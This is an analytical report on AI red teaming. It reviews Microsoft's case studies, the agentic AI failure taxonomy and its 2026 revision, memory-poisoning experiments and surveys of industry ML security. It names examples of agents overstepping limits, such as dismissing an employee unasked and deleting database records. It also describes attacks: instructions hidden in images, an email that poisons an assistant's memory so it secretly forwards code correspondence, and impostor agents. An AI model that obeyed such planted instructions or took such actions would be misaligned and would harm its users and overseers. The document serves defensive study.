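### What the system can do and where people use it

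Two questions help the team predict impacts. The first is what the system can do. A small model that can't decode a message can't follow instructions hidden in it, so testing it with encoded prompts may waste time. Larger models tend to know more about dangerous subjects. They also follow instructions better, which makes them more useful but can make them easier to misuse.

The answer changes when the bank upgrades its model, so the bank should revisit any test it skipped. Members of the team made a similar point in a 2024 BlueHat India talk, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, before publishing the paper. When GPT-4o gained audio and video, they had to assess whether it could form a romantic relationship with a user, which had been less of a concern with earlier models.

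The second question is where people will use the system. The same model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patients' records. An invented detail is harmless in a short story, but in a medical record it could lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment.

### Trying simple attacks first

Many academic attacks compute gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes in its input. An attacker can use gradients to find the most effective change, but usually needs full access to the model and a lot of computing power. The red team found that basic methods often worked as well or better, especially when it combined weaknesses in several parts of a product.

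The paper's first case study involved a model that accepts both text and images. The model refused to help with identity theft when the testers asked in text, but gave advice when they put the instructions in an image. The attack required no knowledge of the model's weights. The case supports the team's advice to try simple attacks first and shows why testers should try every kind of input a product accepts.

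For evidence about real criminals, the team cited *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of web pages and sent 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages and stopped when they had found 100 that might have been designed to fool the detector. The others were unlike its training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

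The phishers behind the 100 pages mostly used simple tricks, often several at once. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20 and left the name out on 16. Apruzzese and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone had computed gradients to make these changes, but acknowledged that they could only be certain by asking the attackers.

Microsoft's paper overstates its case by treating the phishing pages as successful evasions, because the detector had only been uncertain about them. The sample could also miss the best attacks, since a page that made the detector confident it was safe would never have reached the analysts. A phisher computing gradients would aim for that result. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that advanced ones are rare.

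Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams evaded every detector with every page. The winners, a team of two, made only 320 queries, compared with 9,982 for the fourth-placed team, but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. The third-placed contestant, working alone, made 608 queries and finished in 12 days. A red team that reports only query counts may therefore give a poor idea of how much time and labour an attack would take a criminal.

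A team should try more than simple attacks, particularly if the product is a model that anyone can download and modify. McCann (2026) reports in *Microsoft Uncovers ‘One-Prompt’ Trick That Breaks AI Safety Controls* that Microsoft researchers undid the safety training of 15 language models with a small amount of further training.

### Benchmarks, automation and human testers

A safety benchmark gives every model the same questions, so it is useful for comparing models on already defined harms. Red teamers can adapt their attacks to one product and look for harms that no benchmark covers yet, but this takes more work and the results are harder to compare. The team recommends using both.

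In the second case study in "Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products", the testers got a language model to accept the goal of scamming someone, gave it information about persuasion and connected it to software that converts speech to text and back. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. A benchmark could easily miss this kind of risk, because a standard set of written questions wouldn't test that combination.

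But the team did not report trying the system on people, so the case shows that someone could build an automated scammer but doesn't establish how many victims it would fool. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red teaming in general for stopping once harmful content appears, without establishing whether a user could act on it or how much it adds to what she could already do. The same criticism applies to the advice on identity theft, which a criminal may be able to find elsewhere.

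The team uses PyRIT to try more prompts and repeat them, but keeps people involved for three reasons. Language models can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable on specialised subjects such as medicine and chemical weapons. Testers also need to know what counts as harmful in different cultures, and some conversations call for emotional judgement.

The third case study concerned the last of these. Testers played users in distress, such as someone grieving or thinking about self-harm, and examined how a chatbot responded over several messages. The team was working with specialists on guidelines for these tests. It didn't publish results, so the case supports the need for human testers mainly by showing how hard it would be to write a scoring rule.

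Some evidence suggests that safety training carries over between languages. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the models' refusals held up well in all four, although the developers had done the safety training only in English. But all four languages are widely used, and the result may not hold for languages with much less training text. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, from July 2026, acknowledges that no single internal team can fully replicate the specialist, multilingual and regional knowledge needed to find many high-risk failures.

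Companies also have to look after the testers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) warns that repeated exposure to harmful content can cause psychological harm. Microsoft's team recommends letting testers step away from such work when they need to.

### Harms that are hard to measure

An engineer who finds a conventional security bug can usually reproduce it and explain the cause. When a model gives a harmful answer, the team may not know why, how often the model would repeat it, or which similar prompts would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

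In the fourth case study, the testers asked an image generator for pictures of people in everyday situations without specifying anyone's gender. One prompt described a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each prompt 50 times, because bias can't be judged from one picture of a male boss, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

Repeating the prompt lets testers estimate how often the generator draws a male boss, but they must still decide what the rate should be. If 45 of the 50 pictures showed a man, the true rate would probably be between 78% and 97%, so the testers could be confident that the generator usually drew men. The standard could be that half the bosses are women, or that the share of women matches that in some country's workforce, and no number of pictures will settle which is right. The bank should choose its standard before the test, because its staff may otherwise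 be tempted to choose one that the product passes.

### Checking for old bugs

The fifth case study concerned a flaw in conventional software rather than in the model, so safety training would not have fixed it. An application that processed videos with generative AI contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could have uploaded a malicious video to make the server send requests to internal systems the attacker couldn't reach directly (server-side request forgery), and then gained further privileges. The usual fix is to update the component and restrict what it can connect to.

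The speakers at BlueHat India went further and said that traditional failures were "still top billing", even though prompt injection gets all the attention. They mentioned passwords or keys left in a Copilot's source code. This fits Marshall and colleagues' 2019 claim that the software beneath a model is easier to attack. But Microsoft hasn't published a count of findings by type, so readers can't tell whether traditional failures were more common, more serious or only more surprising to the audience.

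The bank has to decide whom to put on the team. People who only write clever prompts would probably have missed the FFmpeg flaw, while conventional security testers might not have thought to put instructions in an image.

### When to stop

The team says that the work of securing an AI system is never finished, so an operation can't continue until testers find no more flaws. It recommends making attacks cost more than they are worth by repeating the cycle of testing and fixing that Microsoft used for Phi-3. RAMPART can rerun the old tests, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), so testers can look for something new in each round.

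The economic rule is easy to apply to a simple fraud. Suppose each attempt costs a fraudster £1, and one in 50 succeeds and earns him £200. He takes in an average of £4 per attempt, so he has a reason to continue. If the bank's fixes cut his success rate to one in 1,000, he takes in an average of only 20p per attempt and loses money.

The rule works less well for attackers who aren't trying to make a profit, and for harms such as damage to a distressed user's health. An attack's success rate can also rise quickly once someone shares a reliable method. The bank would have to decide separately which failures it won't accept, then limit what the product can do if testing can't make them rare enough.

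The team compares today's prompt injections to the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, in which attackers put more data into a program's memory than it had room for. Engineers never eliminated those flaws, but they made them much harder to exploit by adding several layers of protection. The team predicts the same for prompt injections, but the case studies don't test that prediction.

### Can a red team show that a product is safe?

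In the lessons paper, Microsoft reports on its own products. It described the case studies as highlights of a range of vulnerabilities, so it presumably chose them because they were instructive. The team doesn't report how many attacks it tried, how often they worked or how many flaws developers fixed, and it has no comparison group of untested products. The paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, where review is usually lighter than at the main conference. The case studies show that certain failures can happen in real products, but they can't show how common these failures are or whether following the eight lessons finds more of them.

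Feffer and colleagues raised broader doubts about red teaming a year earlier. They accepted that companies may use it effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. All six exercises they examined, including Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The organisers of only three published examples of what they had found.

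Those facts don't prove that the exercises failed, since a developer may fix a problem and then reasonably release the model. Feffer and colleagues also found that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their stronger objection is that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to block it. Microsoft doesn't report whether its team delayed or stopped any of the 100 products.

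The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks in a red-team exercise doesn't mean the risks are low, and that results depend on the team's members, their instructions and the number of attack rounds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out mathematically how much such a result shows. The preprint comes from a security company's research lab, but a simple calculation illustrates its main point.

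Suppose the bank's testers send the email assistant 300 independent attacks and none works. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers have fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, all 300 attacks would fail 97% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence against that rate. The testers would need about 30,000 attacks without a success to have equally good evidence against it.

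Skilled testers can do better than this by choosing attacks that are likely to work. Kaur extends the argument to them and finds that how informative the test is depends on how much more often their method finds failures in a dangerous system than in an acceptable one, not on their success rate. If an automated judge marks an attack as successful against both kinds of system, the bank can't use that result to work out which kind it has.

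Publishing success rates for the 100 products might not have helped much either. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft Research, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike tests or rely on poor measurements. A more useful experiment would have two teams test the same product separately. If one found 20 flaws, the other found 15 and only ten were the same, a standard estimate of the total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, leaving about five that neither team found. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so the real number missed would probably be higher.

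Microsoft's team acknowledged the scepticism about red teaming and offered the paper partly in response. The team's best answer is that it treats red teaming as the first step in identifying harms, followed by separate work to measure and manage them, and not as a certificate of safety. The team left open how organisations should standardise their methods and reports, one of the gaps that Feffer and colleagues had identified. The list of planning questions from Feffer and colleagues would help the bank here. Using it, the bank would state the threshold of acceptable risk before testing begins, and afterwards record the resources used and the person responsible for each fix.

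Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teaming has become a search for flaws in models, when red teaming began as a way of questioning an organisation's plans and assumptions. The FFmpeg case partly answers this, because the team found that flaw by examining the whole application. But the products in the case studies already existed when the testers arrived, whereas Majumdar and colleagues would start when a company first proposes a system, by asking whether the system needs AI. At that stage, the bank could still decide that its email assistant should never display links.

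## Extending the failure list to AI agents

In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues promised to update their failure list as people discovered new ways for machine learning to fail. Microsoft's AI Red Team instead wrote a separate list for AI agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, including Siva Kumar, April 2025) describes 27 failure modes.

Microsoft said at the launch that its red team had catalogued failures from tests of the company's own agents, that other groups in the company had reviewed the list, and that outside developers of agents had given interviews. Many of the entries are still best read as informed predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which announced the June 2026 revision, calls the original "largely forward-looking". Bryan and colleagues analysed systems that they expected people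 to build as well as existing ones. They illustrate each failure with an invented scenario and report detailed test results for only one.

### Sorting failures by harm and by novelty

A security failure in the 2025 taxonomy is a loss of the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, a fraudster might get the bank's refund agent to send him another customer's payment records. A safety failure harms users or society. In one of the taxonomy's scenarios, an agent schedules meetings for staff around the world and favours those in the US, so everybody else has to work awkward hours.

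Bryan and colleagues also separate novel failures, which can occur only in agentic systems, from existing failures, which other AI systems share but which agents make more likely or more damaging. They list 16 security and 11 safety failures, and ten of the 27 are novel. Most of the novel failures involve several agents working together. For instance, an attacker might add an agent with the same name as the system's security agent, so that the other agents send their work to the impostor.

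These categories don't depend on intent, the criterion that had made some failures hard to place on the 2019 list. "Excessive agency" is a security failure even though its scenario has no attacker. A manager asks an agent for advice about a struggling employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to dismiss him. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would fit "insufficient isolation", in which an agent reaches systems outside its intended scope, and an engineer could record the incident that way without deciding whether software can be an adversary.

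The new division also has unclear cases. The dismissed employee suffered a kind of harm that belongs under safety, so an organisation with separate security and safety teams would need both to review the scenario.

### What the taxonomy keeps from 2019

Bryan and colleagues don't match their entries to the 2019 list, so the comparison below is an interpretation based on the descriptions.

| 2019 list | April 2025 taxonomy | Change |
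|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | The same three, as the definition of a security failure | Kept |
| Intentional or unintentional | Security or safety | Replaced |
| Poisoning of training data | Poisoning of an agent's memory or knowledge base | Replaced |
| Reprogramming | Agent compromise; cross-domain prompt injection | Replaced |
| Supply-chain attack, backdoor, exploited software dependency | Tampering with tools, or with the process that creates new agents | Partly kept |
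| Reward hacking, side effects | An agent that puts its objective ahead of people's safety | Replaced |
| Perturbation, physical adversarial example | None | Left out |
| Model stealing, model inversion, membership inference, malicious provider | None | Left out |
| Distributional shift, natural adversarial examples, common corruptions, incomplete testing | None | Left out |
| None | Impersonation and other failures between agents | New |
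| None | Bypassed human approval; consent without enough information | New |
| None | Emotional attachment to an agent; an organisation forgetting how to do its own work | New |

The change to poisoning matters most for a bank that rents its language model. An agent continually reads new documents and saves new notes, and through these an attacker can change its behaviour without retraining the model.

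AI agents can fail in ways that resemble reward hacking and side effects. In one scenario, an agent assigned to add entries to a nearly full database deletes all the old entries to make room. The loss of company records is a side effect of the task, like the vase the robot knocks over in the earlier example.

Bryan and colleagues excluded failures that agents inherit from the generative models inside them, unless acting as an agent adds something new, but the excluded failures still matter. If the refund agent consults the bank's fraud detector, someone can still copy the detector, and an engineer would need the 2019 list to find that threat.

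### The memory-poisoning experiment

Bryan and colleagues tested only one failure in detail: memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false information or hostile instructions into the notes an agent keeps between tasks. They built an email assistant with GPT-4o and gave it a memory for facts, past events and procedures. The assistant decided for itself what to save and when to look something up. It could reply to an email, ignore it or notify its owner.

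The assistant first received an email that combined an ordinary question about software documentation with an instruction to forward future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address. It then received 30 harmless emails, ten of which concerned internal code and needed a reply. The attack succeeded in four of the ten cases. In the other six, the assistant hadn't checked its memory before replying.

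The researchers then changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory before answering. The success rate rose to more than 80%.

Ten cases are too few to give a precise rate, since four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The explanation is more convincing than the numbers, because the researchers looked at why each attack failed. In the first round, the assistant obeyed the planted instruction whenever it retrieved it. The change that made the attack work better was also reasonable, since an assistant that doesn't read its notes isn't much use.

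The owner might not have noticed anything wrong, because the poisoned assistant handled unrelated emails normally. Given a simple instruction to forward messages, it often mentioned the forwarding in its replies, but the researchers found a wording that made the leak much harder to notice.

Bryan and colleagues suggested requiring outside approval before an assistant saves anything, and checking that a retrieved memory is relevant and accurate before the assistant acts on it. They didn't test either measure. Requiring approval for every memory would also remove much of the convenience of an assistant that remembers things by itself.

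Independent research supports the main finding. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for memory poisoning. They found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover these attacks. An attacker may not need to send a document or an email. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment called MINJA, in which attackers planted lasting malicious records just by sending the agent queries.

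Checking each note as the agent saves it is a limited defence. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such checks were much less effective against anything more complex than direct corruption of the memory. According to *MemoryDojo* (2026), which summarises that work, some records become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when something later triggers them. For example, the refund agent's memory might contain one note that disputes marked R7 already have approval and another that a certain customer's disputes are marked R7. A filter that checks one note at a time would probably accept both.

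### Companies that poison memories to advertise

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to poison the memories of AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The buttons opened a visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, and some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in industries such as health, finance and legal services. Free tools let any website owner create such a button.

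The researchers had been looking for a different attack, in which a prepared request sends the assistant to a malicious website. Noam Kochavi, one of them, said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) that the word "remember" stood out among many innocent requests for summaries. Attackers took less than a year to exploit agents' memories. Giorgio Severi, who led the 2025 memory experiment, said on the same podcast that he would have expected it to take much longer. He also distinguished the attack from ordinary prompt injection, which is somewhat transient, whereas a planted memory can influence an assistant repeatedly.

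Microsoft's report is good evidence that companies are trying to poison AI assistants, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. The researchers counted prompts, not poisoned assistants, and found that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time. The serious harms in the report, such as a finance chief signing a large contract because of a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

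In a less harmful case, the landlord might click one of these buttons on a plumber's website, and his assistant may then favour that plumber whenever he asks for a recommendation. He can usually delete the memory in the assistant's settings if he thinks to look there.

### Seven failures added in June 2026

Microsoft gave four reasons for revising the taxonomy:

- The red team now had a year of tests on agents in use.
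- Computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen as a person would, had moved from research into products.
- OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026, had spread very quickly. An early security audit found 512 vulnerabilities, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools. In 2025, public records listed 99 vulnerabilities in software related to it.

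The examples below are invented and use the bank's refund agent.

| New failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply-chain compromise | A component from a supplier contains hostile instructions in plain language | An update to a currency plugin tells the agent to send customers' details to the plugin's maker |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the job change what the agent is trying to achieve | A "service guideline" in an email leads the agent to aim for happy customers instead of correct refunds |
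| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims an identity or powers it doesn't have, and another agent believes it | The agent that reads emails claims to be the fraud team's agent and approves a refund |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen instructs the agent without a person noticing | A shop's web page contains instructions in text too small for people to read |
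| Session context contamination | Information planted early in a session distorts later decisions | A customer's first message mentions a false refund policy, which the agent applies an hour later |
| Abuse of MCP and plugins | An attacker exploits the way a protocol connects agents to tools | A calendar server changes how the agent uses the bank's payment tool |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals how it works | The agent tells a customer which refunds need an employee's approval |

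The supply-chain entry differs from the 2019 entry of the same name because the attacker doesn't need to touch a model's weights or add malicious code. Changing a sentence in a tool's description may be enough, and a conventional malware scanner would not detect it.

Like a perturbation attack in the 2019 taxonomy, a visual attack is unlikely to be noticed by a person looking at the same screen. But a perturbation works by making a model misread its input, while the refund agent would read the tiny text correctly and follow it.

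Some of the new entries overlap. A hostile tool description could count as a supply-chain compromise or as abuse of MCP, depending on whether the engineer is looking at where the tool came from or how it influenced the agent. Session contamination can also become memory poisoning if the agent saves the false policy for later. Because two engineers could reasonably put the same incident under different entries, the revision is more useful for planning tests than for counting incidents.

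Capability disclosure seems inconsistent with Microsoft's severity ratings, which exclude leaked system prompts. Microsoft argues that a leaked prompt mostly harms a chatbot's reputation, whereas an agent may reveal its tools and its rules for asking permission. A company that reads only the severity table could overlook this risk.

### What a year of testing found

Microsoft reports that its red team exploited human approval bypass more consistently than any other failure. Cross-domain prompt injection remained the most reliable way into a system, consistent with Bryan and colleagues' 2025 view that it was potentially the most significant failure for agents. The testers often combined these injections with memory poisoning, so one hostile document could affect many later sessions.

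Session contamination also worked well. It was hard to detect because each step could look normal and most of the systems could not analyse a session as a whole. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of how the agent worked, and the testers could often get those details by asking the agent.

These findings are hard to compare because Microsoft describes frequencies in words, such as "high" and "very high", rather than counts. "Very high" could mean nine systems out of ten or just more than any other failure. Microsoft also doesn't state in the announcement how many agents the team tested or how often it tried each attack. If testers began most operations with prompt injection, for example, it would appear in most of their findings.

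Microsoft wrote that the year's tests had falsified some of the 2025 predictions, but didn't name them in the announcement. A list would let a team with limited time test for other failures first.

### Controls as design choices

Microsoft recommends keeping an inventory of everything an agent uses, including code, plugins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions. The bank would approve a particular version of the currency plugin and keep using it until someone had checked the next one. This would catch the hostile update, but it would also slow down updates. It wouldn't help if the first version the bank approved was already hostile and the reviewer missed it.

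An inventory also can't list inputs that don't exist yet, such as an email a customer will send tomorrow. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) describes how attackers can influence an agent through its data sources and memory as well as its tools. The paper supports Microsoft's description of the problem but doesn't test whether inventories prevent attacks.

For systems with several agents, Microsoft advises giving each agent a credential that others can verify cryptographically. The bank's payment agent would then reject a message labelled as coming from the fraud team if it lacked a valid credential. Separate identities also let the bank give each agent only the permissions it needs and record which agent took each action.

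A valid credential doesn't prove that an agent is behaving properly. If an attacker uses an email to take over the real fraud agent, the agent's messages will still have a genuine signature, so the bank should limit what even a verified agent can do. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, cites research showing that developers often design agents to trust their collaborators by default. As with inventories, the independent evidence is about the weakness, not whether the remedy works.

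Whether an action needs human approval should depend on how easily the bank can undo it and how much damage it could do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a three-tier version of this approach. The refund agent could look up a payment by itself, notify an employee when it drafted a letter, and wait for approval before it sent money. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends deciding explicitly what oversight each type of action needs, and reserving confirmation for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or unusual.

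Microsoft recommends that fixed rules, not the model's judgement, determine when the agent must ask for approval. The request should describe the pending action based on the actual tool call, because an agent under an attacker's influence might describe it misleadingly. It should also list combined actions separately. An employee at the bank would then see the amount and the destination account, not just "resolve dispute".

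The two design guides explain tiered approval but don't test it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment with approval screens, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four designs. The experiment concerns how to present evidence to a reviewer, including the combined consequences of several actions, so the bank can't use it to decide which actions to put in which tier.

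To prevent session contamination and memory poisoning, Microsoft recommends tracking the provenance of each piece of information in an agent's context. If the agent's summary still labels the fraudster's claim to have passed all identity checks as "customer email", the payment software can reject it as proof. The label has to be kept each time an agent summarises the information or passes it to another agent. Bryan and colleagues had listed the loss of such labels as a separate failure. The bank could also start a new session for each dispute, so that one customer's claims couldn't influence another's refund, but the agent would lose context that might have been useful.

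Researchers are developing related controls, including *PACE* (2026), which links what an agent may do to the provenance of its information. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) quotes figures showing that Progent, a system that restricts an agent's privileges, cut the success rate of indirect prompt injection on one benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. These results are encouraging, but they come from Progent's developers and concern a related technique, so they don't validate Microsoft's recommendation. The bank would also want to test the control against attackers who know about it, because feature squeezing failed that kind of test.

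## Whether organisations were equipped to do this work

Threat modelling, testing and triage all require staff who understand attacks on machine learning and have tools to deal with them. In 2020, most organisations seem to have had neither. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations and reported that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. All eight authors worked at Microsoft, including Siva Kumar and Marshall, who led the writing of the 2019 failure list and threat-modelling guide.

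### The 28 organisations

Kumar and colleagues limited the study to organisations with fairly mature investments in machine learning, but don't explain how they found them. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees and ten were small or medium-sized. Ten worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare, four in government, two in consulting and two in banking. There was also one each from social media analytics, publishing, agriculture, urban planning, food processing and translation. (That makes 29, so either one of the counts is wrong or one organisation appears twice.)

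The researchers interviewed two people at each organisation, the developer who led model building and the person who secured the infrastructure, except where one person did both jobs. Sixteen organisations built their models with toolkits such as TensorFlow, ten used machine learning as an online service, and two built their systems from scratch. All the organisations were familiar with the Security Development Lifecycle for ordinary software, though the larger ones followed it more formally.

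The researchers asked whether each organisation secured its machine learning systems. They then went through the eleven attacks on the 2019 list and asked which one would affect the organisation most. They left out the six unintentional failures.

All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. But only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about malware and targeted phishing emails, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts also assumed that toolkits from companies such as Google and Facebook were already secure against these attacks.

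The figure of 25 out of 28 comes from the paper's introduction. The detailed results give 22 out of 25, leaving out three government organisations that didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction apparently counts those three as unequipped. The percentage is nearly the same either way (89% and 88%).

| Attack that would affect the organisation most | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
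| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Perturbation | 2 |
| Reprogramming, physical adversarial example, malicious provider, supply-chain attack, exploited software dependency | 0 |

These answers also add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, which a financial technology company mentioned by name. Its lead over model stealing could easily be chance, since a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 45% of the time if organisations feared the two attacks equally. Most respondents also had no working knowledge of the subject before the interview, so the table mainly shows which description worried them most.

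### How much the interviews can show

The study is good evidence that organisations with reason to be prepared were often unprepared, but it can't give a reliable percentage for industry as a whole. Even if the 25 organisations that answered had been a random sample, the true share without the right tools could have been from 69% to 97%.

The sample wasn't random and could be biased in either direction. More than three-quarters of the organisations were in fields that Kumar and colleagues call security-sensitive, so they may have been better prepared than average. But organisations that wanted help from Microsoft may have been more willing to talk to its engineers. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells cloud services and security products. The study included no startups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe.

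Nobody checked the interview answers by inspecting or attacking the organisations' systems. "The right tools" could also mean different things to a hospital and a cybersecurity company. The interviews predate the wide use of generative AI, so they can't show whether organisations were ready for prompt injection.

### Gaps from design to incident response

Kumar and colleagues compared machine learning with ordinary software and listed what was missing at each stage of development. For most of the gaps, they don't say how many organisations had the problem, so the list probably draws as much on the authors' experience as on the interviews. The last column of the table below compares their list with Microsoft's later work.

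| Stage | Gap in 2020 | Microsoft's later response |
|---|---|---|
| Design and coding | No shared, searchable catalogue of attacks | A threat matrix developed with MITRE |
| Design and coding | Little guidance on writing secure machine learning code | Review of training code, in the 2021 risk framework |
| Testing | Few tools for analysing models | Counterfit, PyRIT and a backdoor scanner |
| Testing | Very few red teams for AI | The AI Red Team's published lessons |
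| Deployment | No automatic security tests when developers change a model | RAMPART, for AI agents |
| Deployment | No centres where outsiders could inspect models and platforms | No clear counterpart |
| Monitoring | Security staff can't see what a model is doing or share ways to detect attacks | Central logs and regular reviews, in the 2021 framework |
| Incident response | No agreed way to track and score vulnerabilities | MSRC's severity classification |
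| Incident response | No plan for containing an attack | Formal procedures and practice runs, in the 2021 framework |
| Incident response | No established way to investigate the cause | Records linking each model to its data, in the 2021 framework |
| Incident response | No established way to repair a model and check the repair | Recovery planning, in the 2021 framework |

Incident response was the hardest part to adapt. When ransomware infects a computer, staff can disconnect the computer and look for other infected machines. Disconnecting a model may break other systems that depend on its answers. Microsoft could suspend its chatbot Tay, but a company may have no easy way to withdraw a model that runs on its customers' devices. Kumar and colleagues didn't know how an engineer could confirm that a repaired model no longer had the weakness and still worked as well as before.

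### The 2021 risk-assessment framework

Microsoft cites the result of 25 out of 28 in introducing its 2021 framework, and says customers knew they needed to secure AI but didn't know how. It adapted ISO 27001:2013, an international standard for managing information security, so that organisations could add AI to assessments they already conducted.

The framework covers data collection and processing, training, deployment, monitoring, incidents and recovery, as well as general policies. For each control, it describes a threat and gives guidance. For example, a team should keep a list of trusted data sources and get a manager's approval before using any others. The team should give every newly trained model a version number and be able to trace the model back to its data. If the team finds that a model used untracked data, it should take the model out of production.

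This would have helped the bank whose customers' answers to "Was this you?" became training labels. Microsoft says that a team training on data from a model's everyday use should treat it as new data and not automatically trust it. The bank would therefore have had to review the payments and labels before using them.

The guidance on incidents is less useful. Microsoft names the lack of a playbook as the threat but doesn't provide one. It tells organisations to establish a formal process for reporting a general list of problems, such as lost equipment and human error. It doesn't explain how to contain a poisoned model, a question Kumar and colleagues had left open.

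The severity ratings are also ambiguous. A model trained on sensitive personal data meets the criteria for both "critical" and "high", so the bank could give its fraud detector either rating. Microsoft's sample table of attacks gives poisoning a high impact but a low likelihood, and model extraction a low impact but a high likelihood. The poisoning rating fits the interviews fairly well, since the researchers asked about effects, not likelihood. The model extraction rating fits less well, since six organisations chose model theft as the attack that would affect them most. Microsoft offers the table only as a starting point and expects each organisation to make its own.

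The framework mostly helps managers find what is missing and assign someone to deal with it. Microsoft recommends repeating the assessment regularly, and says an organisation with no security programme should start elsewhere.

### Later studies

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people, mostly practitioners, for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They recruited unpaid respondents from their own contacts, social media and online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Respondents came from at least 26 countries. Up to 35 were academics without industry experience, so the survey may understate how often attacks happen in companies.

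Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said that they had seen someone get around an AI system, but only five clearly described an attack on machine learning. Two of those five reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In the most detailed case, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. The other 19 answers described data breaches or conventional attacks, or were too vague to classify.

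Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about the most pressing security challenges before mentioning any particular attack, and counted 21 references to attacks on machine learning and 35 to conventional security. Poisoning was the attack respondents feared most. Grosse and colleagues couldn't confirm that practitioners saw such attacks as futuristic, but about half the respondents thought one was unlikely in the next 12 months.

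Respondents had more protective measures in place if they had already experienced an attack, expected one, or worked at an organisation with more experience of AI. The organisation's size made no significant difference. Size appeared to matter in the 2020 study, where all six organisations ready to assign staff were large or governmental. Grosse and colleagues instead counted general measures such as documentation and incident response, which a small company may have without employing a specialist.

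Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, to find out why so few teams defended their models. They recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $89 each. They left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half the participants didn't know about adversarial machine learning, only one had implemented a defence, and none monitored models for adversarial attacks.

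Lack of knowledge was only one cause. Participants often worked separately from security staff and the colleagues who collected the data. Many didn't know who was responsible for protecting a model. Some had no time to build defences, and others thought clients would refuse to give up any accuracy. University and online courses rarely covered the subject, and participants found the research papers hard to apply.

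Misunderstanding how attackers gain access could also make a system look safe. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, the most common reason for dismissing perturbation was that an attacker couldn't access the data. That can be true of a model that only employees use. But one participant interviewed by Mink and colleagues offered a model to customers online and still believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's servers, when sending queries could be enough.

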